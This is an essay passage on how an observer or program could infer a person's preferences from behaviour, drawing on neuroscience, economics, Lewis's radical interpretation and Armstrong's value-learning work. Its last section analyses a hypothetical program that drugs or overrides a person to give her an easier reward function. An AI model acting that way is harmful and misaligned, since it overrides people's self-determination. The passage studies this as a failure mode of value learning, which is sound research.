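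Addiction is also where our conclusions depend most on how we label the parts. If the system that a cue activates is supposed to forecast pleasure, then a strong response to a drug that brings little pleasure is a bad forecast. That is like a false belief, so we can call the choice a malfunction. But Robinson and Berridge hold that dopamine makes the drug "wanted" and doesn't produce enjoyment. On their account, we could describe the same response as a strong desire that the addict would rather not have. Most people would probably still think she had made a mistake, because of what the drug does to her life and what she says about it, and I suspect few addicts would object. Measurements of her brain can support the claim that a cue caused the choice, but not the claim that a choice caused this way should count for less.

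### Whether brain data can bear on preference at all

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that brain data are irrelevant to preference in the economist's sense. An economist who writes that someone prefers tea to coffee is summarising that person's choices. She may add that the person behaves "as if" maximising a utility function, but the function is only a convenient way to write the summary. If a scan found no such function in his brain, he would still choose tea, so the summary would still be correct.

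Kable and Glimcher rejected the view that preference functions are merely an "as if" description of choice, and wrote that they are part of its neural mechanism. But their experiment doesn't refute that view. They estimated each person's discount rate, k, from choices and then looked for brain activity that matched, so the scans could not have revealed a preference that wasn't already evident from the choices.

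A brain scan would add to what we know about a person's preferences only if it conflicted with his choices. Suppose a man always chooses tea, but the brain regions whose activity usually tracks value respond more strongly to coffee. We might conclude that he prefers coffee and keeps choosing tea by mistake. However, we link those regions to value because their activity usually matches what people choose. To rely on them over his choices, we have to assume that people mostly choose what they prefer and that he is an exception. That assumption is reasonable, but it is normative and doesn't come from the scan.

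Gul and Pesendorfer define what someone prefers as whatever they choose. This definition works well for predicting what people will buy, but it leaves no room for mistakes. A program that adopted it would order milk chocolate for the misled shopper whenever the bars came in printed wrappers. So their argument shows that we need a different meaning of "preference" if we want to help people who err, and that we have to choose that meaning ourselves, more than it gives us a reason to ignore the brain.

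### Changing a part of an artificial agent

Some of the practical obstacles to studying brains don't apply to artificial agents. An engineer can record every number inside a trained neural network, change a few of them and run the network again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain. But the numbers come out of training without labels, so the engineer starts with white-box knowledge and still has to work out what the parts do.

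Suppose a warehouse robot takes each parcel to the lorry waiting for it, which today is at bay 3. An engineer finds a dozen numbers in the robot's network that vary with where the lorry is. She overwrites them with the values they usually have when the lorry is at bay 5, and the robot sets off for bay 5. This shows that the numbers affect where the robot goes, but not whether they represent a goal, a belief about where the lorry is, or just an instruction to turn left.

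She can partly tell these apart by making the robot's task harder. She blocks the direct route to bay 5, where there is no lorry, and watches what the robot does.

| What the robot does | What the numbers probably represent |
|---|---|
| Turns towards bay 5 and gets stuck at the barrier | A steering instruction |
| Goes round the barrier and leaves the parcel at the empty bay | A goal of reaching bay 5 |
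| Goes round the barrier, finds no lorry and starts looking for it | A belief that the lorry is at bay 5 |

This is better evidence than a correlation, but the conclusion in the last column is still only probable. A robot with poor eyesight might leave the parcel at the empty bay because it wrongly believes that the lorry is there. To rule this out, the engineer has to assume that the robot's beliefs respond to what is in front of it, or test its eyesight separately. She can run thousands of such tests, so she may well become confident about this robot. A network with no separate goal would be harder to interpret, because its tendency to find lorries might be spread over the whole network, as the tendency to play good poker is spread over Alice's table of calls and folds.

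Experiments that stimulate the brain raise the same question, but with far fewer tests. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), electrical stimulation has shown that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices. Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity* that stimulation caused risk-averse behaviour in people. They interpret orbitofrontal activity as reflecting stable preferences about risk. But someone may turn down a gamble because she has come to dislike risk more or because she now thinks she is less likely to win, and we can't tell from her refusal alone which of these the stimulation changed.

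### The inner rational agent

Some critics think no part of an agent holds its preferences. If observers calculate an agent's preferences, as the commenter on *Learning human preferences* suggested, no part of the agent has to hold them. Preferences could still be real. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, outside every part of the ring, but we can calculate exactly where it is. However, there is no agreed way to calculate preferences, as there is for a centre of gravity.

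Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who seem to assume that people have such an inner part. These economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, a procedure known as *preference purification*. Infante and colleagues argue that this implicitly divides a person into an inner rational agent, which has the real preferences, and a psychological shell that distorts them. The economists draw heavily on psychology to explain the shell but give no psychological explanation of the inner agent, whose rationality they take for granted.

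An experiment with coffee mugs shows why this matters. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. People seem to mind losing a mug more than they enjoy gaining one. Being told that you already own the mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference looks irrational, but it is unclear whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

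The same problem arises with snacks. Office workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later, and they were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. The time of day when they chose seems a poor reason to eat differently the next week, but that doesn't tell us whether they would do better with an apple or a Mars bar. If each worker had a rational agent inside, the answer would be whatever that agent wanted. Without one, we have two conflicting choices and no obvious reason to call either of them the distortion.

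Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. When suppliers sell identical energy at different prices, customers who don't choose the cheapest have probably made a mistake. But we can rank these options by price without considering the customers' psychology, and there is no similar way to rank a mug against a sum of money.

### Purified preferences without an inner agent

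The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that preference purification doesn't need an inner agent. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, recounts his example of a woman who cares about her health but occasionally goes on sugar binges, which she knows are bad for her and regrets straight afterwards. Hausman thinks her concern, regret and knowledge are enough to support the claim that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues answered that the example makes sense only if we assume an inner agent.

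Beck tries to end this deadlock by separating two ideas of rationality. *Procedural* rationality requires a person to reach her attitudes by the right process, such as correct reasoning. If purified preferences are the output of such a process, something in her head has to carry it out, so the account again needs an inner agent. *Structural* rationality requires only that her attitudes fit together, however she formed them. Beck defines her purified preferences as those she would have if she met the requirements of structural rationality. Nothing inside her has to produce them, just as a crossword can have a correct solution that nobody has filled in.

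"Structural" here does not refer to assumptions about an agent's parts. Beck's proposal is attractive because it makes no claim about what those parts are. It does assume that people themselves accept the requirements, so that an economist who corrects their preferences isn't simply imposing her own standards.

The proposal answers the objection that purified preferences need a psychological mechanism that doesn't exist. It helps less with the mug. A student who values the mug at $3.12 whether she is choosing or selling is consistent, and so is one who values it at $7.12 or $5 in both cases. Requiring consistency rules out the combination of prices that people actually show, but it allows any single price. Beck admits that his account faces several challenges that positing an inner agent would have avoided. He suggests meeting them by treating preferences as evidence of what is good for a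 person, rather than as what makes it good.

A more cautious method, which Beck attributes to later work by Bernheim and Rangel, uses only preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. Suppose a student would choose the mug over any amount up to $3.12 and would sell it for any amount above $7.12. We can then conclude that she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $10 to the mug, but we can't conclude anything about $5. The method gives no answer for the misled shopper, because her choice between milk and dark depends on the wrappers. We also have to decide that the wrapper is irrelevant before we can use the method, and the label-lover would dispute that.

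### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong goes further than Beck. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he regards an agent's preferences as a stance, an interpretation that we adopt for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. On this view, brain evidence can't show that one interpretation is the true one, but it can still be useful, because we may choose an interpretation that takes account of "liking" or of what a person says she wants.

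Armstrong's preference stance builds on Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for predicting a Go program's moves, but physics works better for predicting a planet's motion. The preference stance is more general because it allows the agent to pursue its preferences badly.

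We adopt the intentional stance to predict an agent, so we can drop it if the predictions fail, but we adopt the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that we can provide it. Compatible pairs all make the same predictions, so we can never learn from a failed prediction that we have chosen the wrong pair.

In everyday life, we seem to predict our friends better when we get their wishes right. Armstrong offers an evolutionary explanation. Our own goals, our sense of what counts as rational and our ability to predict other people evolved together, so we use the same mental machinery for all three, which makes it easy for us to interpret behavior in terms of wishes. The same machinery once made an angry Thor an easy explanation of lightning, although an angry mind is far more complicated to describe than the laws of electromagnetism. Armstrong concludes that an AI system could predict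 people perfectly and decide that they are fully rational without being wrong.

He was responding to a skeptical reader called Veedrac, who compared a reward function to a temperature scale. We could give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and both scales would be about equally simple, but some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, if many reward functions fit one person, that may show only that we can describe her preferences in many ways. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of agony and thinks anyone who denies this has made a factual error.

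Armstrong answered that an outside observer without our empathy would not attribute any particular preferences to us. This doesn't trouble him, because we can define our preferences well enough using our own empathy and reflection. Veedrac then asked about an observer who also understood feelings completely. Such an observer would know that people like some things more than others, which is all Veedrac means by a preference.

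The experiments on rats partly support Veedrac. Licking the lips and gaping are different reactions with different causes, so an observer who studied them would have some reason not to confuse enjoyment with disgust, even though R and −R are equally simple. But Veedrac defines preference as "liking". An observer who completely understood a smoker's feelings might know that he hardly enjoys cigarettes any more, craves them anyway and wishes he didn't. She would still have to decide which of these to count as what he wants.

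## Combining the assumptions and checking the result

An observer who knew everything about a smoker's brain would still need judgements about which of the smoker's actions are mistakes. Those judgements aren't enough on their own, because people can judge only a small share of what an agent does, and the observer has to extend their judgements to everything else.

Suppose people agree that the man who smokes when his colleagues smoke beside him made a mistake with each of his 18 cigarettes. He then orders a third beer with the same colleagues, and nobody has judged whether that is a mistake. If the cigarettes were mistakes because his colleagues set off a habit, the beer may be one too. But if the reason was that he had said he wanted to quit, the beer may be fine, since he has never said he wants to drink less. Both rules fit all 18 judgements, and another evening of smoking wouldn't help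 choose between them.

Some knowledge of the man's brain might give the observer a reason to treat his drinking like his smoking. She would have one if the sight of a colleague's cigarette set off his smoking before he had weighed anything up, and the sight of a colleague's glass did the same for his drinking. She would still have to assume that smoking the cigarettes was a mistake because of this mechanism, since she can't learn that by tracing how the mechanism works.

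*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues in its discussion thread that a set of examples doesn't determine how to generalise beyond them, so whatever favours one generalisation over another has to come from the model or its training. For example, a woman who wants to be healthy and a woman who wants her organs to stay as they are might make the same choices today, but if doctors could replace organs with better machines, the first might accept and the second refuse.

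### Whether structural assumptions can avoid value judgements

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as Hume's "is" and the reward function as his "ought". This comparison is rather loose. Alice's desire for money seems to be a fact about her, and an enemy could acknowledge it without thinking she ought to get any. It works better for mistakes, because saying that Alice made one means that she should have done something else, at least by her own standards.

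Some structural claims involve no "ought" at all. Here are four claims about the chocolate shopper, whose part 1 changed with the wrapper.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The word "sweet" changes the activity of part 1 | Measurement |
| Part 1 predicts how a bar will taste, and changes when the taste surprises her | More measurement |
| Part 1 holds her beliefs | Measurement, once we agree on what a belief is |
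| A purchase that results from a false belief doesn't show what she wants | No measurement |

We could accept the first three claims without any opinion about what is good for the shopper. Even for the third, we seem to need only a definition, much as biologists need one to say which organ of a worm is its heart. But we need the fourth to conclude that she would be better off with the dark bar.

It is harder to avoid value judgements when labelling part of an agent "preferences" than when labelling a part "beliefs". An observer who intends to help an addict will treat him differently depending on whether she labels his "wanting", his "liking" or his cognitive desire as his preferences. Some structural assumptions are free of value judgements, but she can't determine from them alone whose wishes, or which of the addict's wishes, she should act on.

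In the comments on his post *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong makes the stronger claim that even a simulation of every particle in someone's brain would not settle that person's preferences, because preferences are an interpretation of the brain. A reader objected that he knows his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain them somewhere. The reader eventually agreed that he had only moved the problem, because someone would still have to specify which part of the simulation "feels like" having values.

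Armstrong cites the 2018 paper for this claim, but its theorems cover only an agent's policy. Extending them to the agent's whole brain requires a further, philosophical argument, and philosophers had been discussing that question for decades.

### What Lewis needed besides the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how each particle in his body moves, everything that has ever happened to him, and how he would have moved if things had gone differently. We don't know what Karl believes, what he wants or what his words mean, and Lewis asks how the physical facts determine these things.

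Lewis presupposes that two physically identical people couldn't differ in their desires, and that if one person's desires were indeterminate, the other's would be indeterminate in the same way. But inferring Karl's desires from the physical facts also requires principles about how beliefs, desires, speech, perception and action normally go together. Lewis proposes six. He doesn't divide them into normative and structural, so the last column is only one way to sort them.

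| Principle | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, allowing for his different evidence and upbringing | Normative |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Both |
| Truthfulness | Karl wants to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of others | Normative |
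| Manifestation | Karl's beliefs normally show in what he would say | Both |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of Karl's sentences | Structural, but about his language |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours | Neither (a check for consistency) |

Rationalization is partly structural because it connects beliefs and desires to action, and partly normative because it requires the action to be reasonable. Manifestation similarly connects beliefs to speech, but we need some idea of Karl's motives to know when he is lying.

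Charity does the most to separate wants from errors. Lewis doesn't want us to credit Karl with all our own beliefs, since Karl may have had evidence that would have misled us too. Charity therefore favours the misled shopper over the label-lover. Most of us like chocolate for its taste and might avoid a bar marked "sour", so we can explain the shopper's purchases by assuming that she has roughly our values and made a mistake we might have made. Charity also rules out the interpretation that someone always pursues the opposite of what she wants.

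The principles can conflict, however. If a smoker says that he wants to quit and then lights another cigarette, his action suggests under Rationalization that he wants to smoke, while Manifestation gives us a reason to believe that he wants to quit. Lewis suggests that the confused desires of a compulsive thief may be a case where several compromises are equally good and there is no fact about which is right. We should expect most of these conflicts to arise with irrational agents.

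Lewis and Armstrong agree that someone who knew all the physical facts would need something more. Armstrong calls it extra information, while Lewis thinks it consists of common-sense platitudes that implicitly define "belief" and "desire", so anyone who understands the words already has it. Someone building a program that starts without either concept has to supply the principles on both views, but the difference affects where she looks for them. Lewis thinks a definition based on scientific discoveries would change the subject. He would presumably let us use a brain scan to help find Karl's desires, but not to define what a desire is.

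In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott traces many misunderstandings of Lewis to the 1974 paper and recommends Lewis's later work, which divides the principles into two groups that come closer to structural and normative assumptions. *Principles of fit* connect a state's content to its causes and effects. For example, a state that counts as an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. *Principles of humanity* concern which contents are reasonable. For example, we shouldn't attribute to anyone a basic desire for a saucer of mud, or a wish for a long life that applies only to people not born on a Monday.

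Lewis added his other principles because he expected the principles of fit alone to "underdetermine the assignment of content very badly". The correspondence is still imperfect, because his principles of fit already assume that people mostly act sensibly given their beliefs and desires. As Elliott explains, Lewis meant only a modest, error-prone rationality, and didn't think anyone met the ideal standard.

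Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) also suggest how to interpret someone whose mind works abnormally. Suppose one pocket calculator of a mass-produced model is defective, so that the state that normally stores a certain number no longer has its usual effects. If we studied this calculator alone, we would have no reason to think the state stored that number. But we know what the state does in other calculators of the same model, so we say it stores the number in this one too. Lewis proposes to interpret people the same way, using the scheme that works best for their kind.

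Comparing Alice with other people would help if she really does get every poker hand backwards. If we looked only at her, we would relabel her estimate of winning as an estimate of losing and conclude that her beliefs were correct. If the same state in other people's brains represents the chance of winning, we can say that she is wrong. But we have to choose which people count as her kind, and human brains may differ from one another far more than calculators do. Lewis accepts that different choices could give conflicting answers, in which case her attitudes would be indeterminate.

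David Lewis refuses to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the principles yet. This seems a sensible way to respond to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour and simplicity don't single out one interpretation, but it leaves open how many more principles we need and whether anyone can write them down for a program.

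### Whether a few examples are enough

Armstrong considers this in an earlier post, *Learning human preferences*. He imagines giving a program a small set D of labelled examples, such as an experiment on anchoring with the label "bias", or the statement that people rarely think of options they have never seen. The program can also read a huge collection D′ of other texts, including psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels.

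D′ contains a lot of information about preferences, but the program can't use it without some assumption about what a preference is. A program given only data on how people behave would treat a psychology paper as more behaviour. It might infer that the psychologist is perfectly rational and wrote whatever would best serve her aims, whether or not it was true. Adding the policies of everyone on Earth to the data wouldn't rule out this interpretation.

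In the optimistic scenario, the program learns rough categories of preferences, beliefs and biases from the examples in D, and can then recognise that the papers in D′ are about the same things. It uses each paper to improve its categories, which helps it interpret the next one.

In the pessimistic scenario, the examples aren't enough to start this process. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, whether Herodotus had relevant experience, and how much war has changed since then. She would answer these questions using what she already knows about people's preferences and biases, which is what the program is meant to learn.

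Biases may also have too little in common for a few examples to define them. Anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and much less similar to the illusion of control or to hindsight bias, the tendency to think past events were more predictable than they were. A program that had seen only anchoring might group it with a liking for chocolate and leave hindsight bias out. The brain also uses the same mechanisms for different purposes. Armstrong gives the example of moral feelings about purity, which draw on disgust. A program that looked for biases by their mechanism could therefore find preferences too.

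We could correct each error by adding another example, but in this scenario the program would keep making large errors wherever we hadn't provided examples. A more intelligent program would have the same problem, just as no amount of intelligence would help it learn to recognise cats from mislabelled pictures.

Armstrong doesn't say how likely each scenario is, but one way to find out is to give a program examples of some kinds of bias and test it on other kinds.

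### Borrowing people's theory of mind

People already interpret each other without labelled examples of every bias. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong therefore suggests that we could extract the assumptions people use and give those to a program, rather than work out the right ones from first principles. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because people share very similar assumptions.

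A critic asked why it would be easier to learn how people infer values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong answered that once we know the method people use, we can apply it to anyone, whereas we learn nothing about anyone else's values by learning one person's. He added that the method, like other normative assumptions, is part of the definition of human values.

The critic still objected that if we can't identify someone's wants from her behaviour, we can't use her behaviour to identify her method for inferring wants either, because that method is also part of an agent whose rationality is unknown. Armstrong accepted that the two tasks are equally hard but denied that either is hopeless. In *Learning human preferences*, he concedes that in the pessimistic scenario people's theory of mind is as entangled with the rest of the brain as their preferences are. We would then have no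 principled way to find their theory of mind without already having one ourselves.

The problem may be less circular than this suggests. We can predict what people would say about the shopper without deciding whether they are right, just as we can predict what she will buy without knowing what she likes. If we only want the verdict most people would give, we have an ordinary prediction problem with plenty of data. The circularity returns when people disagree, lie, or would change their minds after thinking longer, because we then need to decide which verdicts to trust.

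The critic had this last case in mind. He rejected any design that would attribute values to someone just because his own current model implied them, since he might have bad information or confused ideas. Armstrong asked what it would mean for her to "actually" have other values. The critic tentatively answered that her actual values are those he would attribute to her after a lot of reflection and information. That is reasonable, but it requires a further assumption about what counts as good reflection.

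### An alien who trusts the wrong speeches

An observer who trusts the wrong verdicts may be very hard to correct. In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong imagines an alien, aAlice, trying to learn what humans want. She notices that people say different things in public than in private, and different things when emotional than when calm. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes humans are too.

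Plenty of evidence seems to support her. People praise powerful men in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve these men, so the praise fits their behaviour better than the mockery does. She also finds essays, written calmly, that describe strong emotion as authentic, and she takes these as occasional lapses into honesty.

If we calmly tell her in private that she is wrong, she will ignore us, because she thinks calm private speech is insincere. She may even calmly agree, out of politeness. If we make an emotional speech in public instead, it will sound unnatural, and she will add a rule to her theory that such speeches don't count. This rule is true, since we did write the speech calmly and in private, so her theory gets worse as she adds true statements to it.

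Readers raised several objections:

- One would study how aliens spend scarce energy, instead of asking them what they want. Armstrong replied that an observer who did this to humans might conclude that we don't want to be rich, because we ignore so many profitable opportunities. The reader said we might not have noticed them, as ants don't notice sugar several miles away. Armstrong accepted that, but pointed out that the observer now needs assumptions about what we notice, what we care about and how well we plan.
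- Another would find a fact that people have a motive to lie about, and compare their public and private statements with the truth. This would work for facts. To apply the result to statements about wants, aAlice would have to assume that people are honest about both in the same settings.
- A third doubted that calm private speech is more sincere in the first place. Some people, he said, use strong emotion to express what they would otherwise hold back.
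- A fourth thought that labelled examples would settle the matter, since anyone who wants a program to learn values has to provide some anyway.

The last objection seems right. aAlice has plenty of data but no reliable labels, so her failure doesn't show that she would fail if she had both. But the third objection suggests that people might not agree on the labels. Armstrong isn't sure that the problem is unsolvable, and concludes only that we may need stronger assumptions than we expect.

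### A procedure for checking

One way to address these difficulties is to use both kinds of assumption while tracking how much depends on each. The chocolate auction is small enough to show every step. The shopper bids more when she hears a high number and when the auctioneer calls a bar "sweet", and six explanations fit her bids.

The observer begins by writing down her assumptions. She might make two:

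- Nobody enjoys naming a price close to a random number. (This is normative.)
- The words "sweet" and "sour" change the shopper's bids by changing her beliefs about how the bars taste. (This is structural.)

The danger at this stage is making an assumption without recording it. As Armstrong notes in *Learning human preferences*, programmers may unintentionally supply labels when they correct a program's "obvious mistakes". A programmer who deletes the label-lover for looking silly has made a normative assumption, and if it isn't recorded, nobody can later check how it affected the result.

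Next, the observer lists the decompositions that remain. The first assumption rules out three of the six, leaving a shopper who prefers milk chocolate, one who prefers dark and is misled by the words, and one who prefers dark but also enjoys eating a bar called "sweet". The second assumption leaves only the misled shopper. A real person's policy has too many decompositions to list, so the observer should at least include the ones that always fit, such as the greedy pair and the reversed pair. If these remain, her assumptions are too weak. If no decomposition remains, her assumptions contradict each other. The most misleading result is when one decomposition remains only because she considered no others, since it looks like a discovery.

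She then tests those that remain on human judgements she hasn't used. How much she learns depends on which judgements she holds back. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* distinguishes three senses of generalising well. A program might correctly predict more answers of the kind it has seen. It might extend them to a new kind of case, as when someone who has seen the binary forms of the numbers up to 20 works out the form of 33. Or it might give better answers than the people it learned from. If she holds back a random tenth of the judgements, she tests only the first ability. To test the second, she needs to hold back all the judgements that show one type of bias. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a program would do well on new cases of anchoring and badly on hindsight bias.

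A commenter under the same post suggested a more efficient test. The program would find every generalisation that fits the judgements so far, construct cases on which they disagree, and ask people about those. The post's author replied that people can be unreliable about unfamiliar cases because they contradict themselves, think too little about the question, and sometimes say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. This objection is serious for questions about the far future, but much less so for questions about chocolate.

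The observer also has to decide in advance which judgements will count. If she can dismiss a judgement as insincere after seeing it, as aAlice does, no test can show that she is wrong. And if the judges share an error, an observer who makes the same error will still pass the test.

The next step is to drop or change each assumption in turn. If the observer drops the assumption about random numbers, she can't rule out a second explanation, in which the shopper enjoys naming certain prices, but the shopper still prefers dark chocolate. If the observer instead drops the structural assumption about the words, the shopper may prefer either kind. The conclusion about chocolate therefore depends entirely on the structural assumption, so the observer should focus on checking it. If she used a formula for the planner, she would also need to try slightly different formulas, since small errors in the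 formula can greatly change the inferred rewards. A conclusion fails this step if it reverses when the observer changes an assumption she isn't confident about.

Finally, she compares the regret of each action across the shoppers who remain possible. Suppose she isn't sure how the words affect the shopper, so all three remain possible. The preferred chocolate is worth 8 and the other 6. For the shopper who enjoys the words, "sweet" adds 2 and "sour" subtracts 2. Each bar comes in a printed or a plain wrapper.

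| Order | Regret if she prefers milk | Regret if she prefers dark and the words mislead her | Regret if she prefers dark and enjoys the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, printed "sweet" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Milk, plain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dark, printed "sour" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dark, plain | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the observer can exclude the shopper who prefers milk, she should order dark chocolate in a plain wrapper. That order has no regret under either remaining explanation, so the observer doesn't need to know whether the words mislead or please the shopper. Similarly, when people's attitudes are indeterminate, Lewis suggests crediting them only with the attitudes that all the best interpretations share.

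If she can't rule out that the shopper prefers milk, every order has a regret of 2 under some explanation, so the procedure has failed to find a safe action. She can look for more evidence about how the words work, or leave the choice to the shopper.

### The cost of a wrong answer

A program that simply tried to maximise a person's expected reward might not leave the choice to her. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a program that can either leave someone alone or override her, which means changing her so that she perfectly pursues a new reward function that the program chooses. They mention manipulative advertising as a mild example of such interference, and drugs and forced brain surgery as extreme ones.

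Suppose a drug would make a woman want to hum all day, and she hums after taking it. Two explanations fit her behavior with and without the drug. In the first, she still wants what she always wanted, and the drug forces her to hum. In the second, she is rational throughout, and her reward function always had two parts, one for her ordinary wants if she is left alone and one for humming if she is drugged. Almost everyone would accept the first explanation, so suppose the program gives the second a probability of only 1%.

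If the program leaves her alone, both explanations give the same value, say 10. If it drugs her, the second explanation gives a much higher value, because humming is so easy. Rewards in the paper can't exceed 1 per step, but over 1,000 steps of humming they could add up to 1,000. Suppose the humming barely disturbs the rest of her life, so that it is worth 9 by her original reward function. The expected value of drugging her is

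0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91

which is more than 10, so the program drugs her. With these values, it would do so whenever it gave the second explanation a probability above 1 in 991, or about 0.1%. The damage could also be much worse. If the drug kept her humming in bed and her life was worth only 1 by her original reward function, the expected value would be 10.99, and the program would still choose it.

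The program can choose the new reward function for how easy it is to satisfy, so it will tend to find one easy enough to make up for the low probability. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward for belief in God is supposed to outweigh any doubt that God exists.

The result also depends on how the program compares the two reward functions. If we divided the rewards for humming by 100, the drugged woman would behave the same way, but the expected value of drugging her would fall to 0.1 + 8.91 = 9.01, and the program would leave her alone. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change which action is best under it, but can change which action is best when we average over several reward functions. The observer therefore needs another normative assumption about how to compare them.

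Minimising the worst possible regret wouldn't protect the woman either. If the program drugs her and the first explanation is right, the regret is 1. If it leaves her alone and the second is right, the regret is 990, so the program would drug her. To prevent this, we would have to exclude the second explanation before the final step, however improbable it is.

Even a program with no uncertainty about her original reward function might take control. If her own mistakes reduced the value of her life from 10 to 7, the program could gain 3 by making her pursue her wants perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann define an action as overriding someone's reward function when it leads her to behave in a way that has high regret by that function. They point out that this definition doesn't capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", and that there is no natural default to compare with, so failing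 to make her rational could also count as overriding her reward function.

We could add the assumption that wants don't count if the program produced them. But a program that correctly tells the shopper that the dark bar isn't sour also changes what she tries to buy, and few people would object to that. To distinguish this from the drug, the observer needs structural knowledge of whether the influence corrects the shopper's beliefs or bypasses them. The observer also needs the normative assumption that people may be informed without their consent but not drugged.
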